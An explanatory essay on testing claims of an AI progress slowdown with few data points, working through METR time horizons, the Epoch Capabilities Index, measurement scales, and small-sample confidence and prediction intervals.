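# Testing for a slowdown in AI progress with few model results

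## What counts as a slowdown and what data can show one

AI companies release new top models several times a year, and independent organisations score many of them on standard tests. People plot these scores against release dates to look for signs that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. A claim that progress has stalled often rests on one new model that scored lower than people had hoped, and even the full record includes few models that were ever the best in the world. Standard statistical methods can handle samples this small, and they apply equally to claims of acceleration and claims of a stall.

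The growth rate, or slope, is the change in measured capability per unit of time. A slowdown is a lasting fall in the growth rate on a stated scale, and a plateau is a slowdown in which the rate falls to about zero. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the time of its release. A record-setting model scored higher than every earlier model on a given measure.

### Claims of a stall

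In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and its test results far exceeded what observers had expected. OpenAI took months to release o3 to the public, and Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, found the release underwhelming compared with the December expectations. He wrote the post after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He called that model "a small step for intelligence" in the title and described the releases since GPT-4, apart from o1 and o3, as incremental.

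*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes AI progress as slow. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work.) It calls GPT-4 moderately better than GPT-3.5, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, moderately better again, but the passage gives no scale for measuring these improvements. It compares them with Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, so strictly it claims that growth was modest all along, which is different from claiming that growth fell.

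After GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AGI before 2029 now seemed substantially less likely, even though he estimated that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. He had seen a reasonable case that, by the time GPT-5 came out, models would complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, but they fell well short. Yet he estimated that the length of task models could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record.

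In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (September 2025), Zvi responded to claims that AI progress had stalled. He did not think current AI had hit a wall, and he saw many paths forward if it did. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the post, agreed that rapid progress was indisputable but was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, a claim that measurements of growth rates cannot settle.

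In November 2026, a headline attributed to a Stanford panel a claim about AI that the panel did not quite make. The panel was convened by the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which does so every five years. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, covered its latest edition for The Next Web under a headline in which scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more computing power and data, "is running out of road". According to the takeaways reproduced by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel did conclude that scaling is running into data and compute constraints, but added that this shifts the frontier toward reasoning. The panel also called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expected the next five to surprise people just as much if the pace holds.

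A shortage of inputs is a reason to expect a slowdown, but it doesn't show that one has happened. That reason is also contested. Five days before the AI100 report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would greatly slow progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Stanford also publishes the annual AI Index, and OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* summarizes the 2026 edition as finding that capability is "accelerating, not plateauing".

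### Slower than before, slower than forecast, or stopped

These arguments conflate three claims: that growth is slower than it was, that it is slower than someone forecast, and that it has stopped. By Greenblatt's figures, growth had not stopped and was faster than before, but it was slower than he had thought plausible. METR's figure for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 17 minutes, so an expectation of eight hours was too high by 1.8 doublings, or about eight months of growth at the 2025 pace.

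Each statement needs its own null hypothesis, a precise statement that the data might contradict, often that nothing has changed. For "slower than before", the null hypothesis is that the current growth rate equals the rate over some stated earlier period, so the test compares two slopes. The choice of earlier period matters a great deal. Greenblatt expected doubling times of around 170 days over the following two years, which would be a slowdown from 2025 but a speed-up from the historical average. Claims of acceleration also depend on the period chosen. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that growth in 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

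A claim that progress is "slower than forecast" compares observed progress with a forecast made in advance. The null hypothesis is that the forecast was right, and the test does not use the earlier growth rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a claim of this kind from data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. Models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

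A gap in level, even one this large, is not evidence of a slowdown. A series that is always 33 times lower than another is about five doublings behind it but doubles just as often. Naam also compares growth, noting that between June and October 2026 OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly than two forecasts implied, one from METR's trend and one from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress. But four months is a short period, and the comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI's own rate had fallen.

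Testing a claim that progress has "stopped" reverses the usual logic, because the natural null hypothesis, zero growth, is the claim itself. Rejecting that hypothesis refutes the claim, but failing to reject it may only mean that the data are too few or too noisy to show real growth.

### Two series with few useful points

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the model's working time, and a model is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* derives the horizon from a curve of success against task length, over more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The doubling time is how long the horizon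 takes to double, so a longer doubling time means slower growth. METR originally put the long-run doubling time at six to seven months, compared with roughly two years for Moore's law, so the Effective Altruism Forum post's comparison fails at least on this scale.

METR's January 2026 table, made with the Time Horizon 1.1 task set, contains 11 record-setting models. A test for a slowdown at the frontier therefore has only 11 data points, and only the latest few cover the most recent period. METR also warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete list of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

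The estimates for individual models are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, on the older set of tasks, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the main researchers behind the measure wrote that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and that the slope of the long-run trend was among the numbers that mattered most. This weakens any claim of a stall that rests on a single release.

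The other series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Combining benchmarks is necessary because a single benchmark separates models only while their scores are between zero and full marks, and frontier models pass through that range quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which places models and benchmarks on a common scale, much as chess ratings do for players. It covers around 40 benchmarks and around 200 models.

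The estimate of growth at the frontier uses only those of the two hundred models that advanced the state of the art, so a mid-sized model that scores below the record adds no point to the trend. The ECI and METR's time horizon also overlap in what they measure. Naam notes that among the models METR tested, a gain of about five ECI points went with one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. Agreement between the two series is therefore weaker support than agreement between two unrelated measurements would be.

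Both series keep changing. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Conclusions about "AI progress" therefore depend partly on which of these abilities the series covers.

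### The statistical terms, on an invented series

Suppose a company releases one top model every three months, and years of earlier data show that its models gain 12 points a year on some index. Individual models' scores scatter around that trend in a bell curve, with about two thirds within 2 points of it. Over the latest year, five models score 100, 106, 107, 108 and 110. Somebody announces a stall because the first gain is 6 points and the next three are only 1, 1 and 2.

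The straight line that best fits the five scores has an estimated slope of 8.8 points a year. The first model's residual (its score minus the line's value at that point) is −1.8, and the second model's is +2. Much of the apparent pattern of a fast rise followed by a slow one therefore comes from one low score followed by one high score.

If the company's year could be repeated many times with the same true growth but new random scatter, the fitted slope would vary. The standard error is the typical size of that variation, here about 2.5 points a year. It is used to calculate the 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For this series, the interval runs from 3.8 to 13.8 points a year, which includes both the old growth rate of 12 and half that rate, 6.

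The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen if the null hypothesis were true. The same five scores give a different p-value for each of the three claims, here with an invented forecast of 18 points a year:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | p-value | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is slower than before | Growth is still 12 points a year | 0.21 | Undecided |
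| Growth is slower than forecast | Growth is 18 points a year | 0.0003 | The forecast was too high |
| Growth has stopped | Growth is zero | 0.0005 | The claim is wrong |

Researchers commonly call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. At that threshold, the test reports a change in 5% of series that haven't changed, which is its false alarm rate. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a given size. With five models and this much scatter, the test would almost always detect a complete stop. It would detect a halving of growth about 66% of the time, and a fall by a quarter, from 12 points to 9, only 22% of the time.

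This is why a result that is not significant does not rule out a slowdown. A p-value of 0.21 means that unchanged growth would produce a slope at least this far from 12, in either direction, in about one series in five. It is not the probability that growth was unchanged. If the null hypothesis is instead that growth has halved to 6 points a year, the p-value is 0.27. Anyone who concludes from the 0.21 that growth held steady could conclude from the 0.27, by the same reasoning, that it halved. The five scores are not enough to determine which happened. Real series are harder still to interpret, because analysts must also estimate the earlier growth rate and the scatter from the same few models.

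A statistically significant change in an index can still misstate the change in real progress, because a confidence interval accounts only for random error. METR found that Anthropic's internal index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, well above the value of 1 that would mean no change. But METR gave a wider range, 1.3 to 3, for the true acceleration on well-defined tasks. Infobae reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

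METR wrote that it had not seen any evidence of the exponential growth in time horizons slowing down. How strongly this counts against a slowdown depends on how likely METR's measurements would be to detect one. The same page warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. A slowdown would first appear in the newest models, which those tasks measure least reliably.

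## How the measuring scale can create or hide a slowdown

A growth rate depends on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 75%, then to 87.5% and then to 93.75%, at equal time intervals. Progress slows on some reasonable scales for these scores but not on others.

| Scale | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Successive gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
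| Accuracy | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% | 25, 12.5, 6.25 points |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1.10 | 1.95 | 2.71 | 1.10, 0.85, 0.76 |
| Log error (halvings of the error rate) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Questions per mistake | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2, 4, 8 |

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and each gain in accuracy is half the one before. The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, here 1, 3, 7 and 15, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Gains in log-odds shrink more slowly and would level off near 0.69 if the pattern continued. The log-error scale is the number of times the error rate has halved, starting from 100%, and its gains are all equal. The last row is one divided by the error rate, and its gains double each time.

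The same four scores therefore show a sharp slowdown, a mild one, no change or an acceleration, depending on the scale. The rows all contain the same information, since any one of them determines the others.

### Percentages near the ceiling

Accuracy is a poor scale for judging growth near 100%, because no score can go higher. Scores that keep improving must eventually rise more slowly in percentage points, however fast the underlying ability grows.

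A 2017 survey of progress in machine learning claimed that image recognition was improving more slowly, because gains in accuracy were shrinking. Its author withdrew the claim after others convinced her that log error was the better measure. She replotted six image benchmarks on that scale, and with one possible exception they all showed continuing improvement, some clearly in a straight line. On ImageNet, a large photo-labelling contest, log error improved at a roughly constant pace from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

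The possible exception was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its best error rate fell from 0.7–0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% about five years later, then took roughly another fifteen years to halve again. So measuring progress in log error doesn't remove every slowdown.

A more recent example is *Large language models are not improving exponentially* (2026), a reply to the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who had fitted exponential curves to benchmark percentages. His curve for GDPval, a test that compares AI work with that of human experts, would have passed 100% within weeks. The post is right that this makes no sense, but it also concludes that the scores are evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement". Steady growth in log-odds produces a logistic, or S-shaped, curve when plotted in percentages, so the flattening at the top is no evidence that growth in log-odds has slowed. The post notes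 that the latest gain on GDPval, 12 points to reach 83%, was smaller than all the earlier ones, yet that gain closed about 40% of the remaining gap to 100%. The same proportional cut starting from a score of 40% would have added about 25 points.

There is also a theoretical case for log error, which *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out. Suppose a task takes T steps and a model gets each step right with probability e^(−L), where L is the model's loss, a standard measure of prediction error. It then completes the whole task with probability e^(−LT), and when failures are rare the error rate is approximately LT. If loss falls as a power of the computing power C used in training, so that L = A × C^(−α), then

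log(1/error) ≈ α log C − log(AT).

Every tenfold increase in computing power then cuts the error rate by the same factor. If companies also multiply their computing power by a constant factor each year, log error falls by a constant amount each year, and a bend in the line would mean that one of these patterns had changed. But according to the same paper, there is "inherent freedom" in the choice of transformation. The approximation also fails when errors are common.

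At low scores, log error misleads in the opposite direction. If a score rises from 5% to 50% and then to 95%, the two gains are equal in both accuracy and log-odds. But on the log-error scale, the second gain is 3.6 times the first, which could be mistaken for an acceleration.

### How the ECI joins many tests

No transformation helps much once the best models all score close to 100%, which is why the ECI combines easy and hard benchmarks. It does so with one equation:

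score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The equation comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams.

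Equivalently, the log-odds of the score equal α × (C − D). Each ECI point therefore adds a fixed amount, α, to the log-odds on a given benchmark, and this slope differs between benchmarks. *Epoch AI's Methodology* illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

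Models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark let us place the two benchmarks on one scale. For example, if an old and a new benchmark each have a slope of 0.1, and a model scores 82% on the old one and 18% on the new one, its log-odds are +1.5 and −1.5. Dividing the difference of 3 by the slope puts the new benchmark 30 points above the old one in difficulty. An early model that scored 50% on the old benchmark must then be 30 points below a recent model that scores 50% on the new one, even though the two models share no benchmark.

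In practice the slopes are unknown too, and the computer estimates everything at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark, and searched for the values that brought predicted scores closest to actual ones. Epoch AI's current version also gives a range of plausible values for each model. Neither version uses release dates, so the method doesn't force the ECI to rise steadily over time.

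The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every benchmark's slope. Epoch AI therefore fixes two values by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original paper used different conventions, under which GPT-5 scored 2.65. These choices don't affect a test for a slowdown, because if progress falls from 14 points a year to 7 on one scale, it also halves on the others. *Epoch AI's FAQ* says that the absolute slope of progress over time is meaningless, but that relative changes in it indicate faster or slower progress.

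The method's assumptions matter more. The first is that a single number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues concede is "of course not the case". They found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. A company that shifted its effort from one kind of task to another could therefore change its ECI trend without its models getting better or worse overall.

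The second assumption is the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line, on which the score rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 100% and then stays there. It fitted the data as well as the sigmoid did (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.868 against 0.864), so the benchmark scores don't show which curve is right. On the clipped line, going from 75% to 87.5% represents half as much progress as going from 50% to 75%, while on the sigmoid it represents 77% as much.

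I expect this to affect the long-run trend less than it might seem, because the two curves are close together in the middle of the range and harder benchmarks replace the old ones as scores on the old ones approach the maximum.

The choice of measuring scale can affect the newest models more, because few benchmarks still challenge them and more of their scores lie near the top, where the curves separate.

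### Whether capability has equal steps

On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts of the thing measured. In Celsius, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. According to *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interval scale permits only a new zero and a new unit, while an ordinal scale, which gives only the order, permits any rescaling that preserves the order. Comparing growth rates requires an interval scale. Epoch AI says the ECI is one, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it.

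Critics reply that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. As *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes, some specialists in mental testing hold that any order-preserving transformation of the fitted abilities gives an equally valid model. This is easy to check for the ECI equation. Replace every capability C with C* = e^C and every difficulty D with D* = e^D. The equation becomes

score = 1/(1 + (D*/C*)^α)

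and predicts exactly the same scores as before. But a series that gains one unit of C every year is a straight line on the first scale, and on the second it multiplies by 2.7 every year. No benchmark result could show which description is correct.

Other specialists defend log-odds as a meaningful unit, and it does have a clear meaning as a measure of success at answering test questions. But equal gains in log-odds need not be equal gains in ability. On a maths test, going from three right answers per mistake to six is the same gain in log-odds as going from six to twelve, but it may not be the same improvement in mathematical ability.

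Lizka Vaintrob makes a related point about ordinary scores in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026). Her example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard problems. A sudden rise of 20 percentage points means that a model solved 60 more of them. The same rise could come from a real acceleration in mathematical ability or from the model acquiring one skill that all 60 problems needed.

Vaintrob is less worried about METR's time horizon, because an hour of skilled work means something outside the test. METR's formula, which *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) reproduces, is success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where h is the model's horizon, t is the length of the task and β is a slope. It has the same form as the ECI equation, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR sets the difficulties in advance from human working times, whereas the ECI infers them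 from the models' scores.

Even with a natural unit such as time, progress can be measured in hours or in doublings. If a time horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4, 7 and then 11 hours, it gains 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, which is an acceleration. Measured in doublings, the gains are 1, 1, 0.81 and 0.65, which is a slowdown. Measuring capability in hours can give odd results. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12, so in hours that one update was a bigger advance than all progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. On a log scale it was about 1.3 doublings, which is more plausible.

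Equal steps in log time may still be unequal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall linearly with log task length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, the same one for every model, and predicted held-out results more accurately. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

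The flat stretch could make steady progress look like a slowdown. Steadily improving models would double their horizon quickly within the stretch and more slowly once they passed 30 minutes. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, was inside the stretch. The newest models are far beyond it, where the curve is nearly straight, so the problem mainly affects comparisons between recent growth and growth in the GPT-4 period.

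Supporters of both measures can also point to their agreement. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict log horizon from capability, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. The ECI uses no information about human working time, so the rough match between its steps and doublings of the horizon is somewhat reassuring.

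But a high R² is weak evidence that two scales have the same spacing throughout, because any two measures that rise over time will correlate. A series that grows steadily for three years and then at half that pace for a fourth has an R² of 0.99 with a series that never slows. Both methods also assume a logistic curve, and their choices of tasks may be skewed in the same way. Vaintrob suggests that 20 benchmarks showing the same trend might be worth only about three independent data points.

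A commenter on Vaintrob's post offered the more practical defence that lines that have been straight so far tend to stay straight, even if someone had to warp the axis to straighten them. If that is true, a scale can be useful for prediction even if its steps aren't equal in any deeper sense. A bend in a line that had been straight for years would be surprising and would need explaining. Testing for a slowdown "on a stated scale" means looking for such a bend, which would not show that capability itself had slowed.

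### Conclusions that survive a change of scale

Some conclusions need only the order of the scores, so they hold on every scale that preserves it.

| Conclusion | Holds on any order-preserving scale? |
|---|---|
| A new model beat the record | Yes |
| No model has beaten the record for a year | Yes |
| One company reached a given level six months after another | Yes |
| The latest gain was the largest so far | No |
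| Growth has halved | No |
| Growth changed pace in a particular month | No |

Time lags are especially useful here because rescaling the scores does not change them. If a company matched its rival's best model after four months in one year but after nine months in the next, it has fallen further behind on any scale. In the invented series of 100, 106, 107, 108 and 110, every model beat the one before, so, random error aside, progress had not stopped on any scale. But the estimate that growth fell from 12 points a year to 8.8 depends entirely on the spacing of the index.

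An analyst who is free to choose any scale can make a rising series look perfectly steady. For example, replacing each score with the date on which a model first reached it makes the record rise by exactly one year per year. The analyst should therefore choose the scale before looking at the recent results, and for reasons unrelated to them.

Some conclusions do carry over between particular scales, though. Taking logarithms shrinks large values more than small ones, so if the gains in hours are getting smaller over equal intervals, the gains in doublings must be too. Likewise, a slowdown in log error is always a slowdown in accuracy and in log-odds. The reverse does not hold, which is how image recognition could slow down in accuracy while its error rate kept falling by a steady percentage.

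## Estimating a growth rate from a handful of models

Steady exponential growth in time horizons makes a straight line on a log scale, and the slope of that line is the growth rate. METR's method doesn't force the points onto a line, because, as Nguyen and Fithian note, it estimates the horizons without using release dates. Fitting the line is easy, but it is hard to work out how wrong the slope might be when there are only a few points.

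The four record-setting models of 2025 in METR's January 2026 table make a good worked example.

| Model | Release in 2025 | Day | Horizon | Doublings above one hour | Doubling time since the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 0 | 60 min | 0 | – |
| o3 | 16 April | 51 | 121 min | 1.01 | 50 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 164 | 214 min | 1.83 | 137 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 273 | 320 min | 2.42 | 188 days |

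The last column looks like a slowdown, and a big one: the doubling time almost quadrupled within the year.

### The slope and its standard error

Call the release day t and the number of doublings y. Least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, and its slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

Here Σ is the sum over the models, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages of t and y. The average date is day 122. The numerator is 369.9 and the denominator is 44,490, so b is 0.0083 doublings a day, or about 3.0 a year. The doubling time is 1/b, or 120 days.

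In the order of the table, the residuals are −0.30, +0.29, +0.17 and −0.16 doublings. They determine the standard error of the slope:

s = √(Σ residual² / (n − 2))

SE = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

The number of models is n, and n − 2 is the degrees of freedom, which is the number of data points minus the two fitted parameters (the line's height and slope). The squared residuals add up to 0.226, so s is 0.34 doublings. This means a model typically scores about a quarter above or a fifth below the line. The standard error is 0.58 doublings a year.

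### Why 1.96 is the wrong multiplier

Many people would incorrectly take the slope plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as the 95% confidence interval. With these four data points, that gives a doubling time between 87 and 193 days.

The value 1.96 comes from the normal distribution and is correct when the analyst knows the true scatter. Here the analyst has to estimate the scatter with only two degrees of freedom, and four points can easily fall close to a line by luck. If the true scatter is normally distributed, s is less than half its true value in 22% of samples of this size. The interval is then far too narrow, and the analyst can't tell this from the data.

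Student's t distribution allows for this. It replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier that depends on the degrees of freedom:

| Models | Degrees of freedom | Correct multiplier for 95% | True coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.71 | 70% |
| 4 | 2 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 5 | 3 | 3.18 | 86% |
| 11 | 9 | 2.26 | 92% |

With four models, the supposed 95% interval misses the true slope 19% of the time, so a test that uses it has nearly four times the intended false alarm rate. Even with all 11 record-setting models in METR's table, the error isn't quite negligible.

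The correct interval is 3.03 ± 4.30 × 0.58, or 0.53 to 5.54 doublings a year, which gives a doubling time of about 66 to 690 days. This range is lopsided around 120 days because a doubling time is one divided by a slope, so slopes near zero become very long times. It is therefore safer to do the arithmetic on the slope and convert at the end.

This interval is so wide that it contains almost every proposed growth rate, including all three of METR's own estimates: doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The four records of 2025 therefore cannot show whether progress was faster or slower that year than in the years before.

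### Testing the run of lengthening doubling times

The doubling times of 50, 137 and 188 days suggest a slowdown more because of their order than their average. But each depends on just two scores, and consecutive doubling times share a score. If o3 happened to score too high, the first doubling time would be too short and the second too long, so one error would look like two pieces of evidence for a slowdown.

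The growth expected between releases is also small compared with the noise. With a steady doubling time of 120 days, the 51 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 should have brought 0.42 doublings. The difference between two scores that each scatter by 0.34 doublings has a standard deviation of 0.48. So even with steady growth, o3 would have scored below Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost one time in five. Growth rates would fall twice in a row, as they did here, in about 16% of steady series with these release dates.

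A more formal test adds a curvature term, c × t², to the line and checks whether c differs from zero. The best-fitting curve bends downward, and its doubling time rises from 64 days in February to about 970 days in November. The estimate of c is 1.7 times its standard error. But fitting three parameters to four points leaves only one degree of freedom, so the estimate would have to be 12.7 times its standard error to reach the usual threshold. The p-value is about 0.34.

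This is a very weak test: four points would have to lie almost exactly on a curve before it could report one.

### Predicting the next model

To judge a single disappointing release, it helps to know what range of scores an unchanged trend would allow. A prediction interval gives this range. It is wider than a confidence interval for the line, because the new model will scatter around the line too:

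SE of prediction = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

The 1 under the square root represents the new model's own scatter, the 1/n represents the uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term represents the uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the further ahead the date t₀ is.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, which is day 346, or 224 days after the average date. The three terms are 1, 0.25 and 1.13, so error in the slope (1.13) already adds more uncertainty than the new model's own scatter (1). The standard error of prediction is 0.52 doublings, and multiplying by 4.30 gives 2.23 doublings each way, a factor of 4.7. The line reaches about 9 hours on that date, so the 95% prediction interval runs from about 2 to 42 hours.

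METR (2026) put Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, comfortably inside the range and somewhat above its centre. (The comparison is slightly uneven, because METR corrected its method between the January table and this figure.)

The interval is so wide that hardly any score could have fallen outside it. If growth had stopped in November, the new model would have scored about the same as Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes, which is well inside the interval. To fall below it, the model would have had to score lower than o3. The upper end, 42 hours, is far beyond the 16 hours up to which METR trusts its measurements. With these four models as the baseline, one more release could not have shown a slowdown or, realistically, an acceleration.

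A longer history gives a narrower range. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR extrapolated several years of growth in OpenAI's models and got an upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. That is a third of the upper end of the range here, even though it is for a later date. But METR's range is narrower because its projection assumes that the trend did not break and the growth rate of those years still applies, which somebody who claims a slowdown disputes.

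Even with the longer history, one new result may not do much to narrow down the growth rate. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. METR found that this was within the 95% intervals of both a trend that doubles every seven months and one that doubles every four months.

### The conjecture of a slowdown after o3

During 2025, several people suspected that growth had jumped with o3 and then slowed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the data fit a "one-time bump" at o3, followed by growth closer to the historical average. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdko (2025) posted METR's results on the forum LessWrong as they came out, and the replies show how single releases strengthened this suspicion. When Claude Opus 4 scored 80 minutes, slightly below o3, the commenter Cole Wyeth thought it looked more like the slower trend from before reasoning models. When Claude Sonnet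 4.5 scored just below GPT-5, Wyeth wrote that the faster exponential some people had expected "did not hold up", but conceded that this was one data point and that he might soon be proven wrong.

The three records from o3 to Opus 4.5 show slower growth than the full set of four, with a fitted doubling time of 158 days compared with 120. But three points leave only one degree of freedom, and the 95% interval runs from 74 days to no growth. That interval includes both the four-model estimate and Greenblatt's historical average of about 210 days.

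Starting the count at o3 is also a problem because o3 lies well above the fitted line, and growth measured from an unusually high score tends to look slow. We can't tell from the scores whether o3's extra 0.29 doublings were a real one-time bump in ability or luck on METR's tasks. If they were luck, later models could look disappointing just by being ordinary.

Most of the apparent slowdown disappeared when Opus 4.6 was added. The line through o3, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 has a doubling time of 122 days, almost the same as for the original four models, with an interval of about 72 to 400 days. The downward-bending curve had predicted around 5 hours for Opus 4.6, less than half of what METR measured. The interval still includes 210 days, so the conjecture is not refuted, but it isn't needed to explain these scores.

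Fitting all five models gives an estimate of 109 days, with an interval of 79 to 174. Adding the fifth model made the interval much narrower, partly because it spread the dates out and partly because the multiplier fell from 4.30 to 3.18. The five-model figures are rough because they mix scores from before and after METR's correction and leave out GPT-5.2 and other models that METR measured in the meantime.

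### Models that resemble each other

All of these intervals depend on the residuals being independent, meaning that how far one model falls above or below the trend doesn't help predict how far the next one will. This is doubtful for AI models, because companies often build a new model on an older one, reuse training data and concentrate on the same skills. Greenblatt thought that GPT-5 probably didn't use a substantially better pretrained model than its predecessors (pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training). If he was right, o3 and GPT-5 may share strengths on METR's tasks, and we would learn less about the trend from them than from two unrelated models.

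The residuals in the example fit this worry well, since both OpenAI models are above the line and both Anthropic models are below it. Suppose that both companies improved at the same steady rate, but OpenAI's models had longer horizons throughout. The best fit under this assumption has a doubling time of 116 days and gives OpenAI horizons 38% longer. Its squared residuals add up to 0.013, compared with 0.058 for the downward-bending curve, which also has three parameters. So steady growth with a constant gap between the companies fits the four scores better than a slowdown does.

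The apparent bend could come from the order in which two companies happened to set records: Anthropic, OpenAI, OpenAI, Anthropic. But this isn't evidence that OpenAI really had a fixed lead, because the company gap has a p-value of 0.16 and such patterns are easy to find after looking at the residuals.

A commenter in tdko's thread, StanislavKrym, made a similar objection to Wyeth and compared models within each company's line. By his figures, Claude Sonnet went from 68 minutes in version 4 to 113 in version 4.5, and OpenAI's best model went from 92 minutes with o3 to 137 with GPT-5. Neither line showed any sign of a stall. The check is sensible, but two points per line are too few to estimate the scatter.

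Correlation also makes the intervals too narrow. If the errors of neighbouring points have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the fitted line follows much of the error that neighbours share. The variance estimated from the residuals is then, on average, less than half the true variance, and the interval for the slope should be roughly 45% wider than the formula gives. Four points are too few to estimate the correlation, so an analyst can only try different values and see how much the answer changes.

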